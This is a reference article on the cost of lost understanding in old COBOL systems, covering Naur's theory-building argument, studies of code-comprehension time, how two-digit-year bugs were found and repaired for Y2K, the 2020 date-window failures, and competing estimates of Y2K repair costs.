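# Y2K repair and old COBOL systems: what it costs when nobody understands the software any more

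## What is lost when the people who understood a system leave?

COBOL is a programming language for business records. A committee of computer manufacturers and users designed it in 1959, with backing from the US Department of Defense, and gave it a vocabulary close to office English. For example, `SUBTRACT TAX FROM GROSS-PAY GIVING NET-PAY` is a working instruction. COBOL programs usually run on mainframes, which are large central computers that handle high volumes of records and transactions. Banks use them to post payments and calculate interest, and governments use them for taxes, pensions and benefits. Much of this work runs in overnight batches, in which a program reads a file of accounts one record at a time, applies the same rules to each, and writes a new file for the morning.

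Nobody has an exact count of the COBOL still in use. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) cites Giga Information Group's estimate that 70 percent or more of active business applications were in COBOL, and Gartner's estimate that mainframes alone held at least 200 billion lines of it. Koskinen gives no date or method for either. Forrester bought Giga in 2003, so the first estimate is probably more than twenty years old. Both estimates are useful only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

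A legacy system is an old system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. COBOL legacy systems became briefly famous twice, first when organisations repaired programs that stored years as two digits before the year 2000, and again when US states were late paying unemployment benefits in 2020. Both episodes raise the question of how much of the cost comes from losing the people who understood the software, and how much has other causes.

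### How the knowledge goes

A program that calculated a pension correctly in 1980 will calculate the same pension from the same input today, provided some machine can still run it. IBM, the main manufacturer of mainframes, has designed its new models to run programs from the old ones. But the laws and products around a program change, so somebody has to keep changing the code. Koskinen cites textbook and survey figures in which enhancements, as opposed to repairs, make up about three quarters of maintenance spending. For each change, the organisation needs system understanding, which is what people know about how a system works, why it was built that way and what a change to it would affect.

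Organisations lose this knowledge in several ways. The simplest is age, since a programmer who was 25 in 1975 turned 65 in 2015. Others leave much sooner. *Measuring Program Comprehension*, a 2018 field study by Xia, Bao and colleagues of developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies, cites earlier work that puts staff turnover in IT companies at 20 to 35 percent. One interviewee, on a project in its maintenance phase, described colleagues who kept leaving for newer projects. They had written few comments, so those who stayed had to read the code afresh for every fix. Outsourcing also causes losses, because the contractor's staff take what they learned about the system with them when the contract ends. Knowledge is also lost when patches go undocumented. A programmer who fixes a payroll run at two in the morning may never update the specification, which then no longer matches the program.

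When the people who understood a system leave, the reasons for its rules can be lost. Suppose a state pays unemployed workers half their average weekly wage. The program finds the average by dividing a worker's wages for the last quarter by 13, the number of weeks in it, but for employer number 4410 it divides by 12. A worker who earned $7,800 in the quarter gets $300 a week under the general rule and $325 under the exception. The programmer who wrote the exception in 1984 knew that employer 4410 was a cannery that closed for one unpaid week every quarter, and that the state had settled a lawsuit by agreeing to leave that week out. By the time she retired in 2009, the cannery had a new owner who never closed it, so the reason for the exception no longer applied.

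Four things that are easy to lump together come apart here:

- The running code, meaning the machine instructions that the mainframe executes, still pays cannery workers $325.
- The source code is the text that programmers read and edit. The state probably still has it, although over forty years an organisation can mislay source code, or keep a copy that no longer matches what runs.
- Documents and tests may exist too: perhaps a manual that gives the divisor as 13, and a test that expects $325 for a sample cannery worker.
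- The knowledge of why the divisor is 12 left with the programmer.

Any competent successor can work out from the source code in an hour what the exception does, but can't learn from it whether the agreement still binds the state. The state may break a legal settlement if the successor deletes the line, or overpay cannery workers indefinitely if the line stays.

### Naur's compiler

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of it to the part of the world it handles,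 explain why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, so that a change fits the existing design. Naur thinks this last ability depends on a feel for similarity, like recognising a face, that nobody can reduce to written rules.

His main evidence comes from work on a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. It sent its proposed extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length, and had instead planned patches that would have wrecked the design. Members of group A saw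 the problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure.

Group B got its compiler, and other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that many shapeless additions had made it useless.

A second case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. The customers' programmers, despite full documentation and training, regularly ran into difficulties that the longtime programmers resolved easily.

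Naur therefore describes programs as alive or dead. A program lives while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. That describes the cannery exception fairly well. Naur also calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone. He would rather have a new team discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more and possibly less.

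Two cases are too few to support all of these claims. Naur took them from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and nothing in the paper shows how typical they are. He also softens the claim himself, writing that hardly any program is entirely dead because new programmers will usually have some knowledge of the old team's theory. He then describes revival as costly and liable to error rather than impossible. He gives no figures to support the claim about the cost of starting again.

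One objection is that good documents and tests can give a successor most of what they need. If the 1984 programmer had added a comment naming the settlement and the reason for it, her successor would have known whom to ask. *Measuring Program Comprehension* gives the objection some support. Two of its authors replayed 200 recorded sessions in which a developer had spent more than twenty minutes on understanding something, to find out why. Missing or thin comments were a cause in 92 sessions, missing or unclear documents in 79 and meaningless names in 75 (a session could have several causes). A better-run project could avoid many of these failures to write things down. *Holding A Theory*, an essay in reply to Naur, adds that the program itself passes on part of its theory, because a reader can trace earlier decisions in the code.

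Still, group B had documents that covered the facilities it overlooked, but it had trouble seeing which pages mattered for the change at hand. Levy and Feitelson's *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, based on interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers, treats understanding a whole system as a separate activity from understanding code, a distinction that probably applies to group B's difficulty. Five of the ten developers whom Xia and colleagues interviewed named unfamiliarity with the business logic as a cause of long reading, yet the researchers attributed none of the 200 replayed sessions to it. A recording can show a programmer tracing a badly named variable, but it is much less likely to reveal that he does not know what a business rule is for.

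Tests have a similar limit. The test that checks for $325 is valuable for catching accidental changes to the exception, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether $325 is still the right amount. So the weaker version of Naur's claim seems right, that good records make lost understanding much easier to rebuild, and that the reason for a rule is the part they most often lack.

### How much time goes into understanding code

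Maintainers spend about half their time understanding the code they are to change, according to a still-repeated finding that Koskinen credits to a 1983 survey by Fjeldstad and Hamlen and a 1984 essay by Standish. Xia and colleagues class the survey as anecdotal. Later estimates vary widely. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) cites a range of 52 to 70 percent from earlier studies, and *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses as a baseline the 70 percent that Minelli and colleagues found. Minelli's figure deserves less weight than it gets, because only seven of the study's 18 participants were professionals, as Xia and colleagues point out, and more than 85 percent of the data came from three doctoral students.

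To improve on this, Xia and colleagues installed logging software on the computers of developers who worked on seven projects in Java and C#. For two weeks, it recorded mouse and keyboard activity in programming tools, web browsers and document editors. After exclusions, the data covered 78 developers and 3,148 working hours. The software sorted the activity into four kinds, and the averages were as follows.

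| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | 57.6% |
| Navigation (searching, clicking through files) | 24.0% |
| Editing | 5.0% |
| Other | 13.4% |

The 58 percent in the first row includes more than the time lost to missing knowledge. The software counted pauses of between one second and five minutes as comprehension, so the figure also includes time spent planning new code. More important, 27 of the 58 percentage points came from web browsers, where developers mostly looked up error messages and solutions or tested web pages. Programming tools account for 20 points and document editors for 10. Time spent with the project's own code and documents is therefore closer to 30 percent, and a team that had written every line itself would still need some of that time.

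Developers seem to spend more of their time on comprehension in maintenance than in new development. The study gives averages of 63 and 54 percent, but it gives the same pair for Java and C#, so one of the comparisons may contain a copying error. The figures for individual projects, which are safer to rely on, range from 56 to 64 percent in the three maintenance projects and from 52 to 59 percent in the four new ones. None of the seven projects used COBOL. The nearest thing to evidence on old systems is a remark by two interviewees who had led the rebuilding of legacy systems with little or no documentation. They said the developers spent more than 90 percent of their time on comprehension.

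A comparable figure from the last two years is hard to find, partly because researchers now categorize developers' work differently. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that they spent about 11 percent of their week writing new code and 9 percent debugging, but the survey had no category for understanding existing code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers how AI tools had changed the time they spent on six activities. By the second of two rounds, 82 percent reported spending less time writing code, and reviewing was the only activity they rated above "about the same". These answers are developers' impressions, and the six activities did not include reading old code.

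The closest thing to a measurement comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of them. When developers could use AI tools, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and reading or searching for information, and about 9 percent of it reviewing and cleaning up the tools' output. The study tested early-2025 tools, and its developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programs were therefore alive in Naur's terms, so the study offers little evidence about a team that inherits a dead one.

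Hours are an imperfect proxy for understanding. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, gave ten experienced developers an unfamiliar application and an AI coding agent, then graded how well each could explain the code they had submitted. One developer could not explain a solution that passed most of the tests, while another clearly explained one that passed few. The researchers acknowledge that ten people are too few to generalise from, but the first developer is a small example of comprehension debt, the gap between the code an organisation runs and the code its people understand.

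### The three parts of a change

Changing a program involves finding what to change, changing it, and checking the result. Suppose the legislature orders the state to average wages over two quarters instead of one. Someone must find every place where the program divides by 13 and rule out those where 13 means something else. A search for 13 will miss the cannery exception, because the number there is 12. The edits take minutes. The program then needs regression testing, to check that the change has not broken what worked before, and someone has to decide what a cannery worker should now receive.

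Recovery cost is the money and time an organisation spends regaining enough understanding of a system to make such a change safely. In an invented example, the programmer of 1984, had she stayed, might have needed 4 hours to find the places to change, 2 to edit them and 10 to check the result. Her successors need 60, 2 and 50. The job takes them 112 hours instead of 16, and the recovery cost is the extra 96 hours, all spent on finding and checking.

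The 16 hours matter as well, because even people who fully understand a system still have to read and test it. In the study by Xia and colleagues, developers with more than five years in the profession still spent 44 percent of their time on comprehension, against 66 percent for those with less than three. Attributing all the costs of finding and checking to lost knowledge would therefore overstate the loss, perhaps badly, and organisations seldom keep accounts that separate recovery costs from the cost of work needed anyway. The rest of this reference is about how much of the finding and checking was recovery cost, first in the repair of two-digit years and then in the benefit systems of 2020.

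## Why was a two-digit year so hard to find and repair?

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote 1965 as 65 to save space. A byte of memory, which holds one character, cost around $1 on the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The punch cards used to enter data had 80 columns, each holding one character. Leaving out the 19s in a personnel record with four dates freed eight columns, a tenth of the card.

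The Senate Special Committee writes that programmers and managers knew about the defect, but that nobody expected the software to survive until 2000. Memory later became cheap, but new programs still had to exchange files with old ones, and the committee explains that the extra work of handling two formats slowed the change to four digits. By the late 1990s, organisations worldwide had to find, repair and test whatever would mishandle dates from 2000 on, a job known as Y2K remediation.

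### An age of 65

Suppose that in 2000 a pension program calculates a man's age from a record that gives his birth year as 65. The COBOL instruction is `SUBTRACT BIRTH-YY FROM CURRENT-YY GIVING AGE`, and the programmer has declared AGE as a two-digit number without a sign, because nobody has a negative age. In 1999 the program calculated 99 − 65 and correctly stored 34. Now it calculates 00 − 65, which is −65, but it stores 65 because the field can't hold a minus sign. The program may then start paying a pension to a man who turns 35 that year.

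In 2000, the program gives everyone's age as the last two digits of their birth year. A woman born in 1935, who is 65, comes out as 35 and may lose her pension. The program correctly gives 50 for someone born in 1950, so a tester who tried that birth year would see no fault. A man born in 1965 comes out as 65 in 2000 and 64 in 2001, and his calculated age falls by another year every January after that.

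IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), a planning guide for customers, gives nearly the same example and notes that the number without its sign is "even less detectable" than the negative one. If the programmer had allowed AGE a sign, the program might have looked up a pension rate for age −65, found none and stopped, and the operator would have known the same night which program had failed. Without the sign, the program stores a plausible but wrong age in the database, and other programs copy it. By the time someone notices, there may be months of bad records to correct.

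Some faults of this kind appeared well before 2000. Dodaro (1998) described one in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A system at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, had wrongly deactivated 90,000 stock items after an incorrect date calculation. The correction took 400 hours of work.

### Why nobody could just search for the dates

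Once a programmer had found the subtraction, the repair was easy. The president of a software company wrote in his ESJ column *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) that the repair routine might be only three lines long. He thought the difficulty was knowing where to insert it, and said no tool could guarantee to find every place.

The obvious method was to search the source code for names that suggest a date. IBM's guide lists about fifty strings to look for, including DATE, DAT, DOB, EXP, END and YY. A search for DAT also finds DATA, which is in practically every COBOL program, and a search for END finds every END-IF. None of the strings finds a hiring date that someone named FIELD-7. COBOL also lets programmers leave part of a record unnamed by labeling it FILLER, and some of them kept dates there. According to a publisher's blurb for a Y2K handbook on InformIT, no outside contractor would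 catch these as quickly as a company's own staff. The blurb is advertising, but the claim is plausible because the staff might remember where the dates were. After finding a date, a programmer still had to trace every field it came from or went to, and then do the same for those fields.

Two-digit years were also stored inside fields that weren't dates. Suppose an insurer numbers its claims by year, so that claim 99-48213 is followed by claim 00-00001. The program that looks up a customer's latest claim takes the highest number, so from January 2000 it keeps returning a claim from 1999. A search for date fields or date arithmetic would miss this problem, because the field is named CLAIM-NO and nothing in the program subtracts one year from another. Any list that a program sorts by two-digit year has a similar problem, because 00 comes before 99.

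Programmers sometimes used the year field for codes, such as 99 for "no expiry date" and 00 for "year unknown". IBM's *Millennium Language Extensions Guide* (1999) mentions programs in which 00 meant "delete immediately" or "never delete". IBM's main mainframe operating system also treated the last day of 1999 as a code for a file that never expires, and IBM kept the code for compatibility. If a user set a retention period that ended on 31 December 1999, the system moved the expiry date to the next day.

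If a program used 99 in a year field to mark permanent records, an otherwise correct date repair could introduce a fault. Suppose the program deletes a record when its expiry year is less than the current year. In 2000, the old version compares 99 with 00 and keeps the permanent records. If a programmer converts all the years to four digits, the program compares 1999 with 2000 and deletes them. The programmer can avoid this only by knowing what 99 means in that particular field, and that knowledge can be lost when staff leave.

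Leap years needed a separate check, because storing the year as four digits doesn't correct a wrong leap-year rule. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A programmer who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right by luck, but one who also knew the rule about 100, and not the one about 400, left out 29 February.

Changing a date format in one program could also disrupt other people's programs. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, sent payment data to the Treasury, which sent data to banks. In October 1997, federal and state computing chiefs agreed to use four-digit years in the data they exchanged. But IBM warned that nobody could know how every other program used a given output, except perhaps in a small installation.

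Some of this difficulty probably came from lost understanding, because the original programmer could have explained the markers and the unnamed fields in a minute. The volume of code was a separate problem. An index of computer failures at SRI, a research institute, includes a report that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had at least 62 million lines of source code to check. Nobody could remember that much code, so the IRS would have had to read or scan most of it even if every one of its programmers had stayed.

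### The five phases

GAO told federal agencies how to organise the work in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide that it issued in September of that year. It has five phases:

1. **Awareness.** Senior managers learn what the problem is, appoint someone to run the programme and give it their formal support.
2. **Assessment.** The agency makes an inventory of its systems, works out what would happen if each one failed, and decides which to convert or replace first.
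3. **Renovation.** Programmers convert, replace or retire the systems, and document what they change.
4. **Validation.** The agency tests each system alone and together with the others. This includes regression testing and runs with the clock set forward and back.
5. **Implementation.** The repaired systems go into service, if necessary alongside the old ones for a time.

Lost understanding would show first in the assessment phase. The agency had to record each system's programming language, owner, and connections to other systems, and whether it had adequate source code and documents. It then had to list the "non-repairable items", which GAO defined as those lacking source code or documentation. A program without source code still runs, but programmers cannot edit it, so the agency had to replace it or try to correct the dates as they entered and left the program.

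Programmers can in principle repair a program that has source code but no documentation, so GAO presumably meant that nobody could do it safely in the time left. The guide gives no figure for how many systems were on the list, but it describes many government systems as 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented.

The assessments went slowly. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 main departments and agencies reported that they had finished. The following March, Dodaro testified that the Air Force had spent over 45 percent of its available time on the first two phases, for which the consultancy Gartner recommended no more than about a quarter of the effort. Lost understanding of the systems could explain the delay, but so could a late start or bad management. GAO thought most federal computing departments lacked the basic practices for a project of this size, so the delay is weak evidence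 that agencies no longer understood their systems.

GAO expected validation to take more than a year and perhaps over half of the budget. One reason is that repairs can cause new faults. For example, SRI's index lists a Y2K fix that caused the IRS to wrongly threaten 1,000 taxpayers.

### Ways to repair a date

The most thorough repair was expansion, which means storing all four digits of the year. IBM's guide describes it as the only complete, long-term solution, but everything that touches the data has to change at the same time. Suppose a record holds a birth date in positions 21 to 26 and a surname from position 27. The date 12 April 1965 is stored as 041265. After expansion it is 04121965, which fills positions 21 to 28 and moves the surname along by two. A program that nobody has updated still reads positions 21 to 26, finds 041219 and interprets the birth year as 1919. It also reads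 65 as the start of the surname. Expansion makes records longer too, and old archives need converting. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, published in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, advised organisations with large applications that had not started by 1998 to avoid expansion unless they had no other choice.

Many organisations used windowing instead. They kept the two-digit years in their files and had the program infer the century from a cut-off year. With a cut-off of 30, the program reads 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The pension program then gives the following ages, again without minus signs.

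| Year of the run | Person born | What the program calculates | Age it reports | True age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1965 | 2000 − 1965 | 35 | 35 |
| 2000 | 1925 | 2000 − 2025 | 25 | 75 |
| 2030 | 1965 | 1930 − 1965 | 35 | 65 |

The repair works for the man born in 1965, but it fails immediately for a pensioner born in 1925, whose birth year the program reads as 2025. In 2030 it also fails for the man, because the program reads the current year as 1930 and calculates his age as 35 instead of 65.

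A fixed window like this one covers the same years until a programmer changes it, whereas a sliding window moves forward with the computer's clock. COBOL still has functions for sliding windows. In one of them, described in IBM's manual page *DAY-TO-YYYYDDD*, the window ends by default 50 years after the year in which the program runs. In 2014 it covers 1965 to 2064, so a stored 65 means 1965. In 2015 it covers 1966 to 2065, and the same 65 means 2065. This is harmless for a credit card's expiry date but unsuitable for a birth date. Neither kind of window can handle a file whose dates span more than 100 years, and sorting needs an extra repair because the files still contain two-digit years.

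Programs could also use different windows. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem* uses 30 as its example of a cut-off, the Senate Special Committee uses 50, and IBM uses 56 in its guide to the COBOL extensions. A program with a cut-off of 30 reads 40 as 1940, while one with a cut-off of 50 or 56 reads it as 2040. If these programs exchange files, the result can be wrong even when each program is correct on its own.

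Another trick was to shift dates back by 28 years. Weekdays repeat every seven days and leap years every four years, so between 1901 and 2099 the calendar repeats every 28 years. The program runs as if 2000 were 1972 and the man born in 1965 were born in 1937, and 72 − 37 gives his correct age, 35. Both 1972 and 2000 began on a Saturday, so calculations that depend on the day of the week also work. ESJ lists keeping the program's logic unchanged as an advantage. But if the logic contains a year, such as a rule for workers hired before 1984, someone has to find that year and shift it too. The method also stops working in 2028, which shifts to 2000.

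Few organisations could convert everything in one night, so most needed bridges, small programs that translate between old and new date formats. A bridge lets one department switch to four-digit years while another waits. But a bridge that turns two digits into four has to work out the century, usually with a window, a rule that uses a cutoff year to assign each two-digit year to a century. Each bridge is also another program to test, maintain and eventually remove.

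The last option was to replace the system. This got rid of the old code, but the new system had to be ready before a date nobody could postpone. In early 1998, federal agencies still had more than 1,100 mission-critical systems to replace, and Dodaro warned that they had a poor record of delivering new systems on time. Replacement also does not avoid the work of finding out what the old system did.

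### January 2020

A program with a cut-off of 20 reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920, so it fails on 1 January 2020. Several products failed that month, and the magazine *New Scientist*, as quoted by Scoop, described the failures as a lingering side effect of Y2K repairs. The evidence for this is mixed.

*The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* report that thousands of cash registers from the Polish manufacturer Novitus could not print receipts. An expired date window would explain this, but that diagnosis seems to rest on the magazine's account. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) reports that the wrestling game *WWE 2K20* stopped working at midnight on 1 January 2020 and that its developers issued a fix within a day. The game came out in October 2019, so it can't contain a repair from the 1990s unless the developers reused very old code.

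New York's parking meters, which stopped accepting cards, are the most famous case and probably the weakest. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, Ducklin doubts that a window was to blame because the city dated the failure to 2 January, a day later than a century error would have appeared. Other reports put it at 1 January, so this argument is not decisive. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* gives a better reason for doubt, citing a *New York Times* report that the meters' operator, Parkeon, had failed to update an anti-fraud setting. City workers had to correct the meters one at a time, according to Government Technology.

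The clearest example is Splunk, whose software collects and searches computer logs. Splunk warned in a notice that a file its software used to recognise dates accepted two-digit years only up to 19, so unpatched copies would misdate data from 1 January 2020 onwards. The company was founded in 2003, so its programmers were not repairing a Y2K fault but seem to have made a similar assumption themselves.

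The claim that 80 percent of Y2K repairs used windowing, which often appears in accounts of these failures, is unreliable. O'Gara (2020) quotes *New Scientist* giving the figure as an estimate for "computers fixed in 1999", while Scoop gives it as up to 80 percent of the "quick fixes" of the 1990s, which is a different group. Neither version gives a source or a method. A high share is believable for organisations that started late, since they had the least time for expansion, but that does not make the figure valid for Y2K remediation as a whole.

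People at the time knew that windows would expire. *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that some officials expected to replace the systems before the windows caused trouble. Don Arnold of the contractor Wang Federal Systems replied that people had said the same about two-digit years. A former Social Security systems official thought the expiry would be no great problem. A window is a reasonable way to postpone the problem for twenty or thirty years if somebody keeps track of it, so both could be right. The Department of Agriculture kept track with a database that recorded which systems had windowed repairs and which years each window covered.

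Without such a record, the repair adds one more undocumented assumption to a program that already had too many. A programmer who reads `IF YY < 30` in 2029 will be able to tell from the line what it does, but not which other systems use the same cut-off or whether anyone meant to replace the program by then.

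## What did Y2K repair cost, and how much of it paid for finding out what the code did?

Estimates made before 2000 put the worldwide cost of Y2K repair at anywhere from $56 billion to $1,200 billion. The low figure came from the market analysts Input, and the high figure was the top of a range that QSM, which sells project-estimating software, found among consultants. The estimators counted different things, and most published before organisations had done much of the work.

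### The estimates

The best-known estimate came from Gartner, which expected repairs to cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* explains that Gartner got the upper figure by assuming 575 billion lines of code were in service, at $1.10 a line, or about $632 billion. That price covered checking and rewriting every line, including those that had nothing to do with dates.

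Charles Billingsley of Input objected that roughly 80 percent of date routines needed no change, because the software never used them in calculations. That would cut the bill to about $120 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that organisations would have to spend a lot of money just to find out which routines those were. He also doubted the 80 percent figure. One Gartner client had checked about 55 million lines and found roughly a million date routines, of which Hall thought 75 percent might need repair. Hall was right that checking was necessary, whatever the percentage, because an organisation can't safely skip the harmless routines until it has identified them.

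In 1998 Tech Monitor reported that IDC, Gartner's main competitor, had surveyed 12,000 businesses and estimated spending of $297 billion for 1995 to 2001. IDC expected spending to peak that year at $87 billion, so much of the total was still a forecast. Tech Monitor took the result as confirmation of Gartner's lower figure, but it may be weaker confirmation than it looks, because some organisations, including the US Army, had based their own budgets on Gartner's price per line.

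For the United States, Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report, put the total at about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, or $365 per resident. They relied on two other estimates:

- IDC calculated $114 billion from surveys of 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses in early 1999. This includes hardware, software, staff and contractors, but leaves out legal fees and the chips inside other equipment.
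- Analysts at the Federal Reserve calculated $65 billion for 1998 to 2000 alone, of which $50 billion was private, $10 billion federal and $5 billion state and local. They took the business share from companies' filings with the stock market regulator and thought it might be too low.

Brown and Campbell were confident that the total would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion. They could not be more exact because Y2K spending is often hard to separate from normal maintenance and upgrades. In IDC's yearly figures, about $79 billion of the $114 billion, or 70 percent, was for the years up to 1998, which were over when IDC ran its surveys. The rest was planned spending. According to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion*, the Commerce total includes an allowance for breakdowns after the date change.

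Jones (1998), in *The year 2000 software problem*, gives a much higher figure for the United States, $277 billion. According to Tech Monitor, only $70 billion of that was for repairing software, and large parts of the rest were for databases and lawsuits. Jones measured software in function points, which count what a program does for its users rather than how many lines it has. He assumed 1.7 billion function points, about 8 percent of them date-sensitive, and an average repair cost of $534 for each date-sensitive one. That comes to $73 billion, close to the $70 billion for software repair. QSM estimates about 100 lines of COBOL per function point, so if all the software had been in COBOL, Jones's price would be 43 cents for every line in service, less than half of Gartner's.

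Even the federal government's own figure, which sounds the firmest, rests only partly on recorded costs. David Walker, the head of GAO, testified at the U.S. Senate's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999) that the 24 main departments and agencies put their total Y2K costs at $8.7 billion in May 1999. Only seven of them reported actual costs for 1996 to 1998. Five mixed actual costs with estimates, nine had not tracked Y2K costs separately, and three did not explain what they had done.

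| Estimator and date | Amount | Scope | Method | Forecast or reported spending | Estimator's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, mid-1990s | $300–600 billion | World | Upper figure: price per line times lines in service | Forecast | Sold research to companies with Y2K problems |
| Input, about 1996 | $56 billion | World | Cost to the 1,000 largest corporations, doubled | Forecast | Sold market research |
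| IDC, 1998 | $297 billion | World, 1995–2001 | Survey of 12,000 businesses | Part reported, part forecast | Sold market research |
| Jones, 1998 | $277 billion, of which $70 billion for software repair | United States | Function points times repair cost, plus databases, lawsuits and other costs | Forecast | Worked in software measurement |
| Federal agencies, May 1999 | $8.7 billion | 24 departments and agencies | Sum of their own reports | Part reported, part forecast | Many were asking for emergency funds |
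| IDC, October 1999 | $114 billion | United States, 1995–2001 | Two surveys | Mostly reported | Updated its estimate for the Commerce Department |
| Federal Reserve analysts, by November 1999 | $65 billion | United States, 1998–2000 | Company filings for the business share | Part reported, part forecast | Had nothing to sell |
| Commerce Department, November 1999 | About $100 billion | United States, 1995–2001 | Judgement from the two estimates above | Mostly reported | Worked with the White House council on Y2K |

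The Commerce figure is the best of these for the United States, mainly because it came late and is based largely on spending rather than on a price per line. The early formulas seem to have overestimated the cost. QSM mentions consultants' estimates of around $30 billion for the Defense Department alone. QSM's own estimate, at about a dollar a line, was $10 billion, though it had to guess how many lines of code the department had. In May 1999, the department estimated its total at $3.66 billion.

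### Search, repair and testing

Brown and Campbell write that most of the cost came from searching for errors and testing the repairs, and that the repairs themselves were relatively inexpensive. Some of the experts they consulted put testing at up to half of the total. Brown and Campbell give no financial accounts that show the split, and their claims cover equipment as well as software.

The equipment contained embedded chips, small processors that controlled things like pumps and traffic lights. It was often hard and expensive to tell whether a chip handled dates, and many businesses replaced the equipment or waited for it to fail. Little of this cost came from recovering lost knowledge, because a company that bought a pump had probably never known how its chip worked.

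With software, the search was expensive because there was so little to find. ADTmag's *Y2K* (2001), a trade magazine article evidently written about 1998, says that about 6 percent of code involved dates, close to Jones's 8 percent. It then works out how much a windowing repair would change:

1. In 1,000 lines of COBOL, about half only declare data, and windowing leaves them alone.
2. About 6 percent of the other 500 lines, or 30, involve dates.
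3. About a tenth of those 30, or 3 lines, need repair.
4. A programmer typically writes or alters about 16 lines for each repair, so 48 lines change.

Programmers or their tools therefore had to go through about 1,000 lines to find 3. The first tools searched for date names, often using a list from the customer, and a team that knew its own programs could supply a better list. Later tools traced how each suspect variable interacted with others, even across programs, so they relied less on what anybody remembered. ADTmag recommends these later tools, so its claims for them deserve some caution. The tools could work out from the code part of what the original programmers had known, but the article does not give their price.

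The figures for testing are higher but less reliable than they look. Howard Rubin, a fellow of the research firm Meta Group, surveyed 100 Fortune 500 companies for a study sponsored by the consultancy Cap Gemini. According to Tech Monitor, about 60 percent of the effort was expected to go into testing, but two thirds of the companies had no detailed plan yet and only a fifth were carrying one out. Their answers also suggested that less than a quarter of the repaired code would go through the full cycle of tests.

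ADTmag gives a similar range, with testing at 50 to 60 percent of the cost of Y2K repair. It explains that consultants based their Y2K cost models largely on experience with ordinary software maintenance, where testing takes 50 to 80 percent of the cost. The Y2K range therefore partly reflects an assumption that the work would resemble other maintenance, and it falls at the low end of the usual share. This makes heavy testing poor evidence that lost understanding made Y2K repair unusually expensive, although lost understanding may well raise testing costs in ordinary maintenance too.

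The Defense Department told GAO that it planned to spend about $525 million, or 56 percent, of $935 million in emergency funds on testing. The rest was for contingency planning ($262 million) and operational evaluations ($148 million). Congress provided this money late in the programme, when many systems had already reached the testing phase, so testing probably took a smaller share of the department's whole Y2K budget.

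Even a team that fully understood its programs would have had to test for new errors. ADTmag assumes 18 of them in the 48 changed lines, more than one for every three lines. Three rounds of testing, each catching 70 percent of the remaining errors, reduce the 18 to 5.4, then 1.6, then 0.5. The starting figure looks far too high. It is half a textbook rate for maintenance errors, on the assumption that date repairs were easier. QSM expects 7 to 12 percent of corrections to introduce an error. With three repairs per 1,000 lines, that is one new error in roughly 3,000 to 5,000 lines, so an organisation with 10 million lines would still introduce between 2,100 and 3,600 errors without knowing where they were.

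### Union Pacific's 29 hours

The railway Union Pacific analysed 7,000 COBOL programs with 12 million lines of executable code and estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, according to a footnote in Brown and Campbell. That is a year's work for 100 people, or one hour for every 60 lines. An average program had about 1,700 lines and would take about 29 hours.

At ADTmag's rates, such a program would contain about five lines that needed repair, or about ten if Union Pacific counted only instructions, not data declarations. Each repair would then take three to six hours. Typing the change would take minutes, so nearly all of that time must have gone to other work, such as finding the line, deciding what to do about it and checking the result.

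QSM assumed that a programmer cost $14,583 a month, including overheads. At that rate, Union Pacific's 200,000 hours would cost about $17.5 million, or $1.46 a line. QSM ran a simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions and got an average of $1.09 a line, ranging from $0.36 to $3.19. Union Pacific's estimate was therefore fairly ordinary for the time, and so a reasonable example.

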